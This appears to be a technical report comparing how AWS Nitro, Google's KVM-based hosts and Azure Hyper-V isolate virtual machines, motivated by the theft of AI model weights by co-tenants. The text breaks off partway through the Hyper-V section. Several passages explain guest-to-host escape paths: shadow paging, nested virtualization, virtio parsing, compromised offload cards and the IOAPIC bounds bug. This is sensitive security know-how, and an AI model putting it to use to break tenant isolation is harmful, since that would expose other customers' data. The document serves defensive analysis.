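# Hypervisor designs at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and their vulnerability records

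## How a cloud host keeps virtual machines apart

A virtual machine is a computer defined in software that runs on a physical one. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure use virtual machines to rent one physical server to several customers at once. Each customer installs an operating system on what looks like a complete computer and has full administrator rights over it. The guest is the virtual machine and everything the customer runs inside it, and the host is the physical server and the provider's own software. Customers whose guests share a host are co-tenants. The hypervisor is the privileged software that divides the host's processor and memory among guests, and it has to stop co-tenants from reading each other's data or disrupting each other's guests.

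A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A lab must load the weights into server memory to train or run the model, and many labs rent their servers. Another customer on the same server who breaks through the hypervisor may be able to read the weights. The lab can't fix the flaw by updating its own guest, because the faulty code runs on the host and only the provider can replace it. The lab therefore depends on how fast its provider patches. The question is whether a host that exposes less code to its guests reduces that dependence. Four designs provide evidence: the Nitro System, which AWS builds from add-in cards, a security chip and a deliberately small hypervisor (AWS 2024); Google's hosts, which run KVM, the hypervisor inside Linux; Microsoft's Hyper-V; and Firecracker, a minimal open-source program for running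 guests on KVM.

### Privilege levels and traps

Processors separate programs by privilege. An operating system's kernel, its core, runs in supervisor mode and controls the hardware. Applications run in user mode and use system calls to request services from the kernel. A guest virtual machine has its own kernel, which is also designed to control the hardware. Intel and AMD therefore added a guest mode with its own supervisor and user levels, so that a guest's kernel can control its own virtual machine but nothing outside it.

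Most guest instructions, such as adding two numbers, run directly on the processor with no help from the hypervisor, according to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*. A few, such as writes to the processor's control registers, could disrupt the whole machine. When a guest attempts one of these, the processor stops the guest and switches to the hypervisor. This switch is called a trap, or VM exit. The hypervisor works out a permitted result and resumes the guest, which continues as if the hardware had executed the instruction.

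KVM splits the work between a part of the Linux kernel, which handles the processor and memory, and an ordinary user-mode process called the virtual machine monitor (VMM), which sets up the guest and emulates its devices. KVM deals with most exits itself and leaves device input and output to the monitor. Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues describe this arrangement for Firecracker in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*. Each guest corresponds to one Linux process, so the host's usual tools for restricting processes also work on monitors. Xen and Hyper-V instead use a privileged virtual machine, called dom0 in Xen and the root partition in Hyper-V, to run the device software for all the others.

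### Memory, shadow paging and nested guests

Guests share the same memory chips, so the host has to ensure that no guest can address another's pages. An operating system gives each application virtual addresses and keeps page tables that translate them into physical ones. When the operating system is itself a guest, the processor translates its "physical" addresses again, using second-stage page tables that the hypervisor controls (EPT on Intel, NPT on AMD). The guest can write anything into its own page tables, but it has no address for a host page that isn't in the second-stage tables.

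Older processors could do only one translation in hardware, so hypervisors used shadow paging. The hypervisor built its own table that combined both translations into one step, and the processor used that table. The hypervisor had to update it whenever the guest edited its own page tables. The Linux kernel documentation's *The x86 kvm shadow mmu* describes some of the bookkeeping involved. Each shadow page holds 512 entries, and KVM records which guest page each entry came from, which other shadow pages point to this one, whether it still matches the guest's version, and how many processor registers are using it. All of this code runs in the host kernel, and a guest can trigger it just by editing its page tables.

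Hypervisors still use shadow paging mainly for nested virtualization, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. An inner guest needs three address translations: from its virtual addresses to its physical addresses, then to the outer guest's physical addresses, and then to the host's. The hardware does only two, so KVM merges the second and third into a shadow table and leaves the first to the processor.

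KVM must also imitate the processor's virtualization instructions for the outer guest. On AMD hardware, a hypervisor starts a guest with the VMRUN instruction, which takes a control block describing the guest's registers and the actions that should cause an exit. When an outer guest issues VMRUN, KVM traps it, checks the guest's control block and builds the real one from it. Felix Wilhelm, then at Google's security team Project Zero, reviewed this code in 2021 because it is so hard to get right. He found a flaw that led to what he believed was the first published escape from a guest through KVM alone, without a bug in the monitor. In July 2026, *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) reported that a guest could corrupt the host's shadow pages by its own actions alone, on Intel and AMD hosts that expose nested virtualization.

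### One disk write, step by step

Suppose a guest saves a file on a host that runs KVM with QEMU, the long-established open-source monitor. Wilhelm thinks it safe to assume that the big providers do not run unmodified QEMU in production, but its design is public and anyone can trace it. The guest's disk is a virtio device. Virtio is an open standard for communication between a driver in the guest and a device, which is usually software on the host. Its main idea is that the driver and device exchange requests through shared memory.

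1. The guest's driver writes the request into a ring of descriptors. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Virtio on Linux*, each descriptor is 16 bytes long and holds a buffer's address, its length, some flags and the index of the next descriptor in the chain. No host code has run yet, and the guest has chosen every value.

2. The driver notifies the device by writing to a special address. No ordinary memory lies behind that address, so the processor traps into KVM. KVM looks the address up and may have to decode the guest's instruction in a software emulator to find out what the guest was trying to do. Here the host kernel is interpreting an address, a value and sometimes an instruction that the guest picked.

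3. KVM alerts the monitor. In the slow version it hands the monitor the address, the length and up to eight bytes of data, in a format that the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation* sets out, and the guest's virtual processor waits for an answer. There is a faster mechanism, which the technical notes *ioeventfd irqfd* (2025) describe: KVM signals a separate thread in the monitor and lets the guest run on.

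4. That thread does the real work. Hajnoczi, in *IOThread Virtqueue Mapping*, lists its tasks: parse the request, deal with the disk image's file format, submit the operation to the host kernel and build a response. An attacker has plenty to work with here. The thread must check each address and length against the guest's memory, refuse a chain of descriptors that loops back on itself, and cope with a guest that rewrites the ring from another processor core while the thread is reading it. If the customer also supplied the disk image, the code that reads the image format is handling hostile input as well.

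5. The host kernel's storage code writes to the physical disk. The guest still determines the data and influences the position, but the monitor has composed the request, so the guest has less control over its form.

6. The monitor marks the request as finished and has KVM inject an interrupt, which prompts the guest's driver to collect the result. KVM can emulate the interrupt controller inside the kernel for speed. The guest programs that controller's registers, so this is one more place where kernel code handles values from the guest.

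A provider can remove most of the software between a guest and the hardware by giving the guest a real device, which its driver then programs directly. Hosts often do this for network adapters and compute accelerators. However, devices can use direct memory access to read and write memory without going through the processor, so a guest could make an unrestricted device overwrite the host's kernel. An IOMMU prevents this by translating the memory addresses a device uses, through page tables that the host controls, and blocking any access outside the memory the host has allotted.

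An IOMMU cannot always isolate a single device. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes cards with several functions that may exchange data without the traffic reaching the IOMMU, and an older type of bridge that makes every device behind it look like one. Linux therefore assigns devices in groups that it can isolate from everything else. Direct assignment also exposes the device's firmware to attack by the guest, and the host's software cannot inspect the guest's requests first.

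### What a hypervisor bug gives an attacker

A bug along these paths can crash the host, leak memory, or let an attacker run code in a confined monitor process or in the host kernel. These outcomes have very different effects on co-tenants.

When the host crashes, every guest on it stops, including the attacker's. Other tenants lose running work and perhaps some unsaved data, but the attacker learns nothing about them. An AI lab could have to repeat hours of training, but its model weights would stay secret. A crash of the monitor alone is less serious because it stops only the guest that caused it. QEMU's *Security* documentation classes most such crashes as self-inflicted and does not treat them as security flaws if triggering them requires kernel or administrator rights inside the guest.

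A memory leak, in the security sense, lets an attacker read data that belongs to the host or to another customer on the same machine. Its severity depends on how much control the attacker has over which addresses are read, and on how fast the data comes out. Even a slow leak can expose an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. Model weights are much larger, and copying a terabyte of them at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days. But a slow leak could still put the weights at risk, because a stolen key or password might open the storage system where the lab keeps another copy.

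Running code in the monitor already counts as an escape, because the monitor runs on the host. How much else the attacker can reach depends on how the monitor is confined. It has access to its own guest's memory and disk, which the attacker already controlled. QEMU's developers want it to have as little access as possible beyond that. They want it to run under an unprivileged user account, with no view of other guests' files and a filter that blocks system calls it does not need. If all of these restrictions hold, the attacker can make only the remaining system calls, has no direct access to other customers' virtual machines, and needs a second bug, typically in the host kernel, to get any further. However, the tools that launch QEMU provide most of this confinement, so some hosts may lack it.

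An attacker who can run code in the host kernel can read or alter any guest on the machine, because the kernel controls the page tables, the monitors and the devices. The exception is a guest whose memory the processor encrypts against the host. Wilhelm points out that a provider can sandbox a monitor but not KVM. Kim's *Zapscape* describes a 2026 attack in which a guest exploits KVM's shadow-paging code to run commands on the host with full administrator rights.

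Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced kvmCTF, a bounty program for previously unknown bugs in KVM. It pays $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to any chosen memory address, $50,000 for reading any chosen address, $20,000 for denial of service and $10,000 for a read limited to addresses near some starting point. The program covers only the kernel part of KVM, so it offers no reward for taking over a monitor.

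The same bug can lead to more than one of these outcomes, depending on how much work an attacker puts in. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, an advisory on Januscape, lists instability, denial of service and possibly code execution on the host. The public demonstration only crashes the host, according to Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available*, although some reports claim that a full exploit exists. Wilhelm needed several weeks to turn access to the host's processor registers into code execution. A demonstration that only crashes the host is therefore weak evidence that the bug can do no worse.

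### Attack surface, exposure window and patch urgency

The attack surface is the host code and hardware interfaces that a guest can reach with input it chooses. It is smaller than the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for isolation to hold. For example, the trusted base includes the code that loads the host's firmware, but a running guest may have no way to send that code anything. Configuration also changes the attack surface. KVM enabled nested virtualization by default when Wilhelm wrote, but Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 shipped with it off. A guest cannot exploit Januscape when nested virtualization is off, even though the faulty code is still installed.

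Comparing the amount of code is only a first step, because bugs are not spread evenly through it. Wilhelm wrote in 2021 that the large majority of disclosed vulnerabilities around KVM, and all publicly available exploits, were in QEMU. But Januscape and Zapscape are in the kernel part, and Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* reports another guest-to-host flaw in KVM. Replacing QEMU with a smaller monitor does not protect against a bug in the underlying kernel code if guests can still reach it.

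The exposure window is the time during which an attacker could exploit a bug on an unpatched host. It can open long before anyone reports the bug, since an attacker may find it first, and it closes when that host is running the repaired code. According to Ubuntu, the fix for Januscape has to go into the hypervisor's kernel, so in a public cloud the provider has to apply it.

Patch urgency is the expected harm added by each day without a fix. It is roughly the chance that someone exploits the bug on a given host that day, multiplied by the damage if they do. A bug that guests cannot reach has near-zero urgency, however long it stays unpatched. A bug that only crashes the host is moderately urgent for a lab whose main worry is theft. A bug that reliably lets an attacker into the host kernel is very urgent, especially once instructions for exploiting it are public.

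A provider that patches quickly can shorten only the time customers are exposed after someone reports a bug. A smaller attack surface could also protect them before the report, if the bug would have been in the code that was removed.

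## AWS Nitro: moving devices and control off the host

AWS spent five years moving work off the processors that run its customers' guests. EC2, its virtual machine service, originally used the Xen hypervisor, and dom0 ran the device and management software on the same processors as the guests. That software was expensive. According to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System*, an account on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, the hypervisor and its management work took up as much as 30% of an instance's resources. ("Instance" is AWS's word for a machine it rents out, usually a virtual one.)

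AWS began designing a replacement in 2012. It moved network processing onto add-in cards in 2013 and processing for Elastic Block Store (EBS), its network storage service, in 2014. By 2017 the cards also handled the remaining input and output and ran the control software, so AWS dropped dom0 and introduced a new hypervisor with its C5 instance type.

### The cards, the Security Chip and the hypervisor

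A Nitro server has a main board, which holds the processors and memory that guests use, and one or more Nitro Cards. These offload cards are small computers with their own processors, memory and firmware, and they connect to the main board over PCIe, the standard link for add-in devices. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes what each part does.

The Nitro Controller, the main card, starts first, verifies its own firmware, and then manages the firmware of everything else in the server. It is also the only gateway between the server and EC2's control plane, the set of services that create, configure and delete guests. Other cards handle networking, EBS storage and local disks.

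A guest sees a storage card as a disk that uses NVMe, the usual protocol for solid-state drives. Single-root input/output virtualization (SR-IOV) splits each card's interface into many "virtual functions", and the hypervisor gives each guest its own. This is direct device assignment, using a device that AWS designed for the purpose.

The Controller directs the Nitro Security Chip, which sits on the main board. When the server starts, the chip holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has checked the board's firmware. While the server runs, the chip intercepts attempts to write to the memory that stores firmware. This protection matters most for bare-metal instances, where a customer rents the whole server and runs software on it without an AWS hypervisor. Without the chip, a customer could rewrite the firmware and leave hostile code for the next customer.

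The Nitro Hypervisor runs on the main processors. It divides memory and processor time among guests, assigns them virtual functions and accelerators such as GPUs, and recovers from hardware errors. It has no network stack, no general-purpose file system, no drivers for peripherals and no shell. The Controller keeps a signed copy of it on an encrypted drive and presents that copy to the main board as a read-only boot disk.

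| Job | EC2 under Xen | Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Device emulation | dom0, on the main processors | Card firmware |
| Networking and storage | dom0, on the main processors | Network and storage cards |
| Management commands | dom0, on the main processors | Nitro Controller |
| Protecting system firmware | Xen | Controller and Security Chip, with the hypervisor as a further layer |
| Dividing memory and processors | Xen | Nitro Hypervisor, on the main processors |

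AWS could not move the work in the last row off the host. Software on the main processors still handles guests' traps and controls the second-stage page tables. A bug there could expose everything in the server's memory, including an AI lab's model weights.

### Attaching a storage volume

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* traces what happens when a customer attaches an encrypted EBS volume to a running guest. The control plane checks that the customer has permission to make the request, then reserves a virtual function on the storage card. It also sends the volume's data key, which AWS stores only in encrypted form, to AWS's key management service.

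That service decrypts the key only if the customer has recently authorized it to. It then re-encrypts the key with a public key that belongs to one particular server and sends it to that server's Controller over an encrypted connection. Only a Nitro Card in that server has the matching private key. The card recovers the data key and keeps it in volatile memory while the volume is in use.

The hypervisor first becomes involved when the Controller sends it a command to assign the virtual function to the guest. The hypervisor does so and sends the guest the signal that an ordinary computer would get when someone plugs in a disk. From then on, the guest sends its read and write commands to the card. The card's firmware handles them, encrypts each outgoing block, and communicates with the EBS servers through the card's own network interface.

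When a guest writes to disk, the Nitro card does the work that KVM, the monitor and the host kernel share under QEMU. A flaw in disk emulation would therefore be in the card's firmware, not in the hypervisor.

### How much of KVM remains

AWS's *The Nitro System journey* describes the Nitro hypervisor as custom-developed, minimized and "based on KVM". TechTarget quotes Anthony Liguori, then chief engineer for EC2, as saying at the 2017 launch that Nitro builds on Linux KVM but leaves out "general-purpose operating system components". Gregg (2017), a performance engineer at Netflix, writes that Nitro uses KVM's core kernel module but omits many other components, such as QEMU.

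So AWS kept the kernel part of KVM, the part that contained the Januscape and Zapscape bugs. But AWS may have deleted, rewritten or repaired any piece of that code since 2017, and its design documents don't list which pieces remain. An outsider therefore can't tell from a Linux security fix alone whether Nitro had the same flaw. The answer may also differ between servers. Those with AWS's Graviton5 processors now have a separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, that controls all access to guests' memory, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

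### Passive communication

In production, no part of a Nitro server initiates communication. The hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller on a private PCIe channel, and the Controller waits for authenticated commands from the control plane. Even logs and performance figures leave the server only when the control plane requests them.

AWS's *Passive communications design* gives the security argument for never having the hypervisor or the Controller open a connection. Any attempt to open one means that either the firmware has a bug or someone has broken in, so EC2 can block it and alert staff without mistaking legitimate traffic for an attack.

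This should work well against an attacker who takes over the hypervisor and tries to spread through AWS's internal network. It looks weaker against one who only wants to steal a co-tenant's data. Without making the hypervisor contact anything, that attacker could use it to copy another guest's memory into their own guest, then send the data out over their own guest's internet connection, which AWS allows.

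### No operator logins

AWS states that no person or system can log in to a production Nitro host or read a guest's memory. Staff can do maintenance only through a limited set of authenticated, logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS has also written the restrictions on operators into its service terms (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*).

A drawback of this arrangement is that engineers can't debug subtle faults on production servers. They have to work with the customer to reproduce them on separate hardware.

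For an AI lab, this reduces the risk from a dishonest AWS employee or an outsider who steals an employee's credentials. It does little against a hostile guest, which would attack through the hypervisor or the Nitro cards without needing a login.

### Live updates

AWS can replace the entire running hypervisor while guests keep working, and it calls the effect on performance near-imperceptible. It can also update each card separately. A provider that has to restart customers' guests to install a fix has a reason to delay it, perhaps until a maintenance date, which can lengthen the exposure window. AWS argues that live updating removes the need to weigh customers' convenience against security.

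Updates still take time to reach every host because AWS tests them and releases them gradually. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, another team member or stakeholder and a long-serving EC2 engineer review each change, and automated tests follow. An automated system then signs the software, installs it in waves across data centers and regions, and rolls the change back if something goes wrong. This makes a faulty update less likely to disrupt the whole fleet, but some hosts get security fixes later than others. The document gives no figure for how long a full rollout takes or how much faster it can go in an emergency.

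### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, assessed seven claims:

1. AWS employees have no way to log in to a host.
2. No administrative command can reach customer content on a host.
3. Employees have no way to read customer content on a host's local storage or on encrypted EBS volumes.
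4. Employees have no way to read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization.
6. AWS logs every use of these commands.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can install code on them directly.

The reviewers concluded that the design fully supports all seven. They also noted limits on how many systems one operator can affect in a given period, which should keep the damage from a malicious insider close to that of a small hardware failure.

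Redford and Kuan reached these conclusions mostly by interviewing senior Nitro engineers and reading AWS's documents. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation of particular components in depth. The hypervisor, the firmware, the cards, the cards' software and physical security were out of scope. They say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that AWS built the system as designed.

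The review is reasonable evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep its own staff away from customer data. It provides almost no evidence about whether one customer can break into another's guest, because none of the seven claims NCC Group assessed is about that. AWS sometimes describes the result more broadly. Wilson, for example, tells customers that the review affirmed "all Nitro System security claims", but it affirmed only those seven.

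### The attack surface on the cards

On Nitro, card firmware processes a guest's disk and network requests. Customers have full control of their guest's kernel, so they can replace the normal NVMe driver with one that sends malformed commands, which the firmware must handle just as QEMU does. The cards are part of the host, so every interface they offer to guests is part of the host's attack surface. AWS has moved this part of the attack surface onto the cards and shrunk the rest.

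Moving devices onto separate cards does help security. An attacker who exploits a bug in QEMU can run code on the same processors as other customers' guests, and often needs only one more bug, in the kernel, to reach their memory. A storage card is a separate computer, so an attacker who takes it over still needs a way into the main board's memory. AWS also writes the firmware for a few devices of its own design, while QEMU supports a great many, some decades old.

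A drawback is that few outsiders can study proprietary firmware on a chip that AWS makes for its own servers, whereas anyone can download QEMU and KVM and look for flaws in them. A low number of reported bugs in the cards may therefore be partly due to limited outside scrutiny.

AWS states that it has mathematically proved that the Controller's parser for control messages has no memory-safety errors, whatever arrives over the network and whatever configuration file the Controller reads. The proof protects the side that faces AWS's own control plane, but it does not cover the code that handles guests' disk commands, so the statement in All Things Distributed that formal verification "proves the Nitro System has no bugs" is much too strong.

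What could an attacker reach from a compromised card? AWS has published no full answer, but its documents support some inferences.

A storage card encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way in, so customers' data passes through it unencrypted. It also holds the plaintext keys for the volumes in use. Because one card can serve several guests, an attacker who controls its firmware might be able to read a co-tenant's files, including model weights as a lab loads them from disk, without attacking the hypervisor. The card's chip has protected storage for keys, which may make the keys hard to copy out, but an attacker might still be able to make the card decrypt data. A lab can defend against this by encrypting files inside its guest, an option AWS mentions, so that the card handles only encrypted data.

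A network card is in a similar position because it receives traffic between guests before encrypting it on suitable servers. A lab that encrypts its own connections would expose much less to the card.

Compromising the Controller would do more damage than compromising any other card, because it supplies the hypervisor and controls the main board's firmware. An attacker who took it over could in principle start the server with an altered hypervisor and read every guest's memory. The cards communicate over a private network inside the server. The subordinate cards share the Controller's chip and base firmware designs, so a bug in that firmware could affect more than one card. The Controller's secure boot process would take a server out of service if its stored firmware had been changed, but this startup check doesn't stop an attack on firmware that is already running.

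AWS considers it highly likely that its defenses would detect and block an attacker who tried to get from the main board to the cards, or outward from the cards. NCC Group did not test this claim about the design. AWS's description of the cards also doesn't explain what prevents a compromised card from reading the main board's memory directly. An IOMMU could prevent this if AWS configures it to restrict the cards' access to that memory.

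Nitro cards probably make weights in memory safer, since a bug in device code no longer puts an attacker on the main processors. They offer less protection for weights on disk or in transit, which still pass through code that a hostile guest can reach.

### Nested virtualization on ordinary instances

On February 12, 2026, AWS added an option for nested virtualization to EC2's programming interface, according to *I tried nested virtualization which is now available* (Akaike, 2026). Customers had previously needed to rent a bare-metal instance to run their own virtual machines inside EC2. The feature adds work to the host's hypervisor, whereas Nitro had moved work off the host. The first supported instance types were C8i, M8i and R8i, according to InfoQ (2026), and customers could use either KVM or Hyper-V as the inner hypervisor.

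AWS has since extended the feature. The list in AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now has 18 instance types:

- General purpose: M7i, M7i-flex, M8i, M8id and M8i-flex
- Compute optimized: C7i, C7i-flex, C8i, C8id and C8i-flex
- Memory optimized: R7i, R7iz, R8i, R8id, R8i-flex and X8i
- Storage optimized: I7i and I7ie

All of these instance types use Intel processors, and none is a GPU type. In August AWS also added nested virtualization to WorkSpaces, its virtual desktop service, again excluding GPU models, according to AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces now supports Nested Virtualization* (2026).

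On a bare-metal instance, the customer's hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, with no AWS hypervisor beneath it to attack. On an ordinary instance, it runs on top of the Nitro Hypervisor. AWS describes this feature, nested virtualization, as passing the processor's virtualization extensions through to the guest, but the Nitro Hypervisor still has to merge page tables for the inner guests and check the control structures that the customer's hypervisor gives it. The flaw Wilhelm found in KVM, and later Januscape, arose in code that does the same kind of work. AWS does not say whether Nitro uses KVM code for this work.

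Customers turn the feature on separately for each guest, but a lab gains little by leaving it off, because the danger comes from a co-tenant who turns it on. The lab's GPU servers are probably not exposed, since guests of the listed types would not normally run on GPU hardware. But labs also use ordinary servers to prepare data, store files and manage training runs, and those may hold the passwords or keys that protect the weights. For these servers, a lab could rent bare-metal instances, which have no co-tenants, or choose a type that isn't on the list. The second option is less likely to last, because AWS keeps adding types to the list.

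## Google's KVM hosts and Microsoft's Hyper-V hosts

AWS cut the software on its main processors down to a small hypervisor. Google and Microsoft started with a full operating system on each host and have since removed or moved parts of it. Google's virtual machine service, Compute Engine, runs KVM on Linux, and Azure runs Hyper-V beneath a reduced edition of Windows.

### Google's own monitor

Google wrote its own virtual machine monitor for Compute Engine instead of using QEMU. Honig and Porter explained why in *7 ways we harden our KVM hypervisor at Google Cloud* (2017). QEMU is very complex because it can emulate many kinds of processors and devices, while Compute Engine needed only one processor architecture and a few devices, so its monitor could be much simpler. (Google has since added Arm servers.) They also wrote that Google tests the monitor's components separately, which would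 be extremely difficult with QEMU because its components depend so heavily on each other.

In 2015, researchers disclosed VENOM, a bug in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller that could let a guest take over the virtual machine monitor. Google Compute Engine was unaffected because it didn't run QEMU.

Honig and Porter also cite the monitor's clean security history. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders have had little chance to find bugs in the monitor without its source code, which Google has not published.

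An attacker who takes over the monitor controls an unprivileged process on the host. Google also restricts what that process can do on its internal network. Google explained in a 2017 whitepaper that each guest has its own monitor service with two identities. The monitor uses one for its own requests to internal services and the other for requests on behalf of the customer's guest. This lets Google give each identity only the permissions it needs.

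### Moving device emulation out of the kernel

A new monitor doesn't protect against bugs in KVM itself. *The security state of KVM* (Bonzini, 2014), an account of a conference talk by Andrew Honig, reports that his team at Google had found nine such bugs by late 2014. Of the 15 hypervisor vulnerabilities Honig discussed, the five worst let a guest write to the hypervisor's memory, which would probably let it run code there soon afterwards. Two of the five were in KVM and three in VMware, a rival hypervisor.

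Most of the bugs Google had reported by 2014 were in device emulation. One was in KVM's emulation of the IOAPIC, a chip that routes interrupts from devices to processors. The guest picks a register number, and KVM uses it to calculate a position in a table. The code checked that the position was inside the table, but only in an ASSERT statement, which ordinary builds leave out. A guest could therefore pick a number that gave a position beyond the end of the table and read the host's memory. A debugging build would catch the bad number but crash the whole host.

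KVM emulated the IOAPIC in the kernel for speed, because operating systems of 2007 and 2008 used the chip heavily. By 2014 that reason mostly no longer applied. An instruction emulator made up about 5,000 of KVM's roughly 40,000 lines of code. Dozens of x86 instructions can read or write a device's registers, and KVM had to recognize and carry out all of them.

Honig proposed moving both of these into user space, along with an old timer, an old interrupt controller and most of the code for model-specific registers, which hold processor settings. The goal was to halve KVM's attack surface while slowing large benchmarks by at most 0.1%. The team measured the attack surface in lines of code and in the number of pages of Intel's manual describing behavior the kernel had to emulate.

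Google could attempt this because it chose its own servers. The emulator existed partly to support old processor modes that early Intel virtualization hardware couldn't run, and Google planned to use only newer processors that could run them. Some work had to stay in the kernel for speed. For example, virtual processors in the same guest constantly send each other interrupts, and the hardware of the time could not deliver most of these without involving KVM.

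By January 2017 Google had removed a legacy mouse driver and some interrupt controllers from its hosts and limited which instructions it emulated. Honig and Porter described the wider effort to move code out of the kernel as still in progress. Google's whitepaper from the same year states that Google had moved "some of the control and hardware emulation stack" into an unprivileged process. Neither document gives the share of code that moved.

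Moving code to user space leaves its bugs in place but makes them less urgent to patch, because a guest that exploits a bug in the monitor's IOAPIC code still needs a second bug to reach another tenant.

Google also leaves out features it considers too risky. Linux can save memory by finding identical pages in different guests and keeping only one copy, but Compute Engine does not use this feature. Researchers showed that an attacker could use it to flip bits in another guest's data with Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly accesses neighboring memory cells.

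### Searching for bugs in what remains

Google relies on review and fuzzing for the code that stays in KVM. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Honig and Porter wrote that Google reviews KVM's code for security whenever it adopts a new feature or version. Review and fuzzing had each produced about half of the team's discoveries.

Google put its total of KVM bugs at nine in both 2014 and 2017, so either the later figure was out of date or the team had found very few in between. Honig and Porter also reported that outsiders had found no KVM bugs affecting Google's cloud during the same period, and that KVM had needed no critical security patches in the three years since Compute Engine's beta release. That record was encouraging at the time, but the 2026 bugs show that the code could still contain serious flaws.

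Google continues to search KVM for vulnerabilities. In a 2024 security overview, Google Cloud described Google as the largest submitter of both KVM vulnerabilities and security fixes. Google also pays outsiders for KVM exploits through kvmCTF. If Google finds a bug and patches its hosts before anyone else discovers it, the bug does no harm. This work can therefore shorten the exposure window, although it doesn't reduce the attack surface.

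### Titanium

Titanium is Google's name for its offload cards and the security chips that protect its servers. A card called the Titanium adapter takes networking and storage functions off the main processors, and Google can update each function separately. Offload processors elsewhere in the data center share the work. Google Cloud's *Titanium* lists 11 machine families that use the system, including C3, C4 and Z3. The list isn't meant to be complete, and it includes no GPU families.

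The offload processors also protect Google's storage drives, some of which come from other manufacturers. A guest with direct access to a drive could send it malformed NVMe commands to try to exploit its firmware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that an offload processor filters guests' commands before they reach third-party drives. Google's code therefore receives any hostile input first and becomes part of the attack surface, as with Nitro's storage cards.

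Google uses separate chips called Titan to check that a server starts with approved firmware and software. The checks make it hard for an attacker who has escaped a virtual machine and broken into the host to stay there after a restart, but they don't prevent the escape.

Titanium resembles Nitro, but Google has published less about how Titanium divides the work. Google's documents don't list the devices that the monitor still emulates on a Titanium server, so outsiders can't tell how much of the old monitor's attack surface remains.

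Google's rules on staff access are also a little looser than AWS's. Most employees cannot open a command shell on a production machine, but Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes an exception for a few teams that debug low-level infrastructure. Members of these teams need a colleague's approval. In an emergency that locks staff out of their normal tools, one person can log in alone, and Google records the session.

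### Why the host's Linux kernel remains trusted

Despite this work, a bug in the host's Linux kernel can still break the isolation between guests. KVM shares one address space with the rest of the kernel, including device drivers and the network stack. Bonzini points out that only a small part of this code handles input from guests, so the attack surface is much smaller than the trusted computing base. But nothing isolates KVM from the rest of the kernel, so an attacker who gains code execution in KVM controls the entire kernel.

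The kernel also has many jobs that guests can't directly attack but that it must still do correctly. For example, it decides which physical memory each guest receives. If it gave the same page to two guests by mistake, each could read the other's data without exploiting anything.

Google cannot solve this by moving all of KVM into the monitor. If the monitor could freely write the second-stage page tables, an attacker who took it over could map a co-tenant's memory into their own guest. The code that writes these tables has to stay where the monitor cannot alter it, which in KVM's design means the kernel. The shadow-paging code for nested guests does the same job, so it stayed in the kernel when Google moved other parts of KVM to user space.

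On July 6, 2026, Google Cloud warned in its *Security bulletins* that a guest using nested virtualization could escape through a bug in KVM's shadow paging and compromise the physical host. Neither the custom monitor nor the Titanium adapter protects against this kind of bug.

Google lists two defenses against a guest that has already escaped. One is Confidential Computing, an option that encrypts a guest's memory in the processor so that host software can't read it. The other is the Titan chips, which keep the attacker from retaining control of the host after a restart. A lab that doesn't use Confidential Computing therefore gets little protection for model weights in memory once a co-tenant controls the host's kernel.

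Google runs its own most sensitive services on dedicated machines instead of relying on the kernel alone to protect them, because researchers keep finding ways to gain full privileges through kernel bugs and processor leaks. Customers can get a similar benefit by renting sole-tenant nodes, which are servers that run only one customer's guests.

The kernel's role also makes patching harder for AI labs. To replace a host's kernel, a provider typically moves the host's guests to other servers without shutting them down. *Preserving VFIO PCI Devices During Kernel Live Updates* (KVM Forum, 2025) explains that this isn't practical for guests that use GPUs or for large training clusters. Google was developing a way to start a new kernel on the same host while the guests' assigned devices keep working.

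### Hyper-V and the root partition

Hyper-V is a separate program that runs beneath every operating system on the server, including the host's, and divides the machine into partitions. The root partition runs the host operating system, and each guest has a partition with its own address space. The hypervisor controls the processors and the second-stage page tables. The root partition has direct access to the physical devices and provides virtual versions of them to guests, according to Microsoft's *Hypervisor security on the Azure fleet*.

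This gives Hyper-V a boundary that KVM lacks, so a bug in an ordinary Windows driver does not automatically give an attacker control of the hypervisor. Linux can also act as a root partition. Rientjes (2026), in *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from February 23, 2026*, records a developer's explanation that the root can donate pages to Hyper-V, after which Linux cannot access them. KVM has no equivalent because it is part of Linux.

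The boundary between Hyper-V's hypervisor and its root partition gives co-tenants limited protection. The root partition manages ordinary guests and has to read and write their memory to provide their devices. An attacker who controls the root partition's kernel can usually do the same, so the trusted computing base includes both that kernel and the hypervisor.

### Which Hyper-V code reads guest input

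Guests usually exchange requests with the root partition over VMBus, a set of channels made from shared memory. When a guest sends a network packet by this route, four things happen:

1. A driver in the guest writes a message into a ring buffer that both partitions can access. The guest controls every byte of it.
2. The driver signals the hypervisor, which notifies the root partition. The hypervisor doesn't interpret the packet.
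3. The virtual switch, a driver in the root partition's kernel, reads the message. It has to check each length and offset and work out what the guest wants.
4. The switch sends the packet to another guest or to the physical network adapter.

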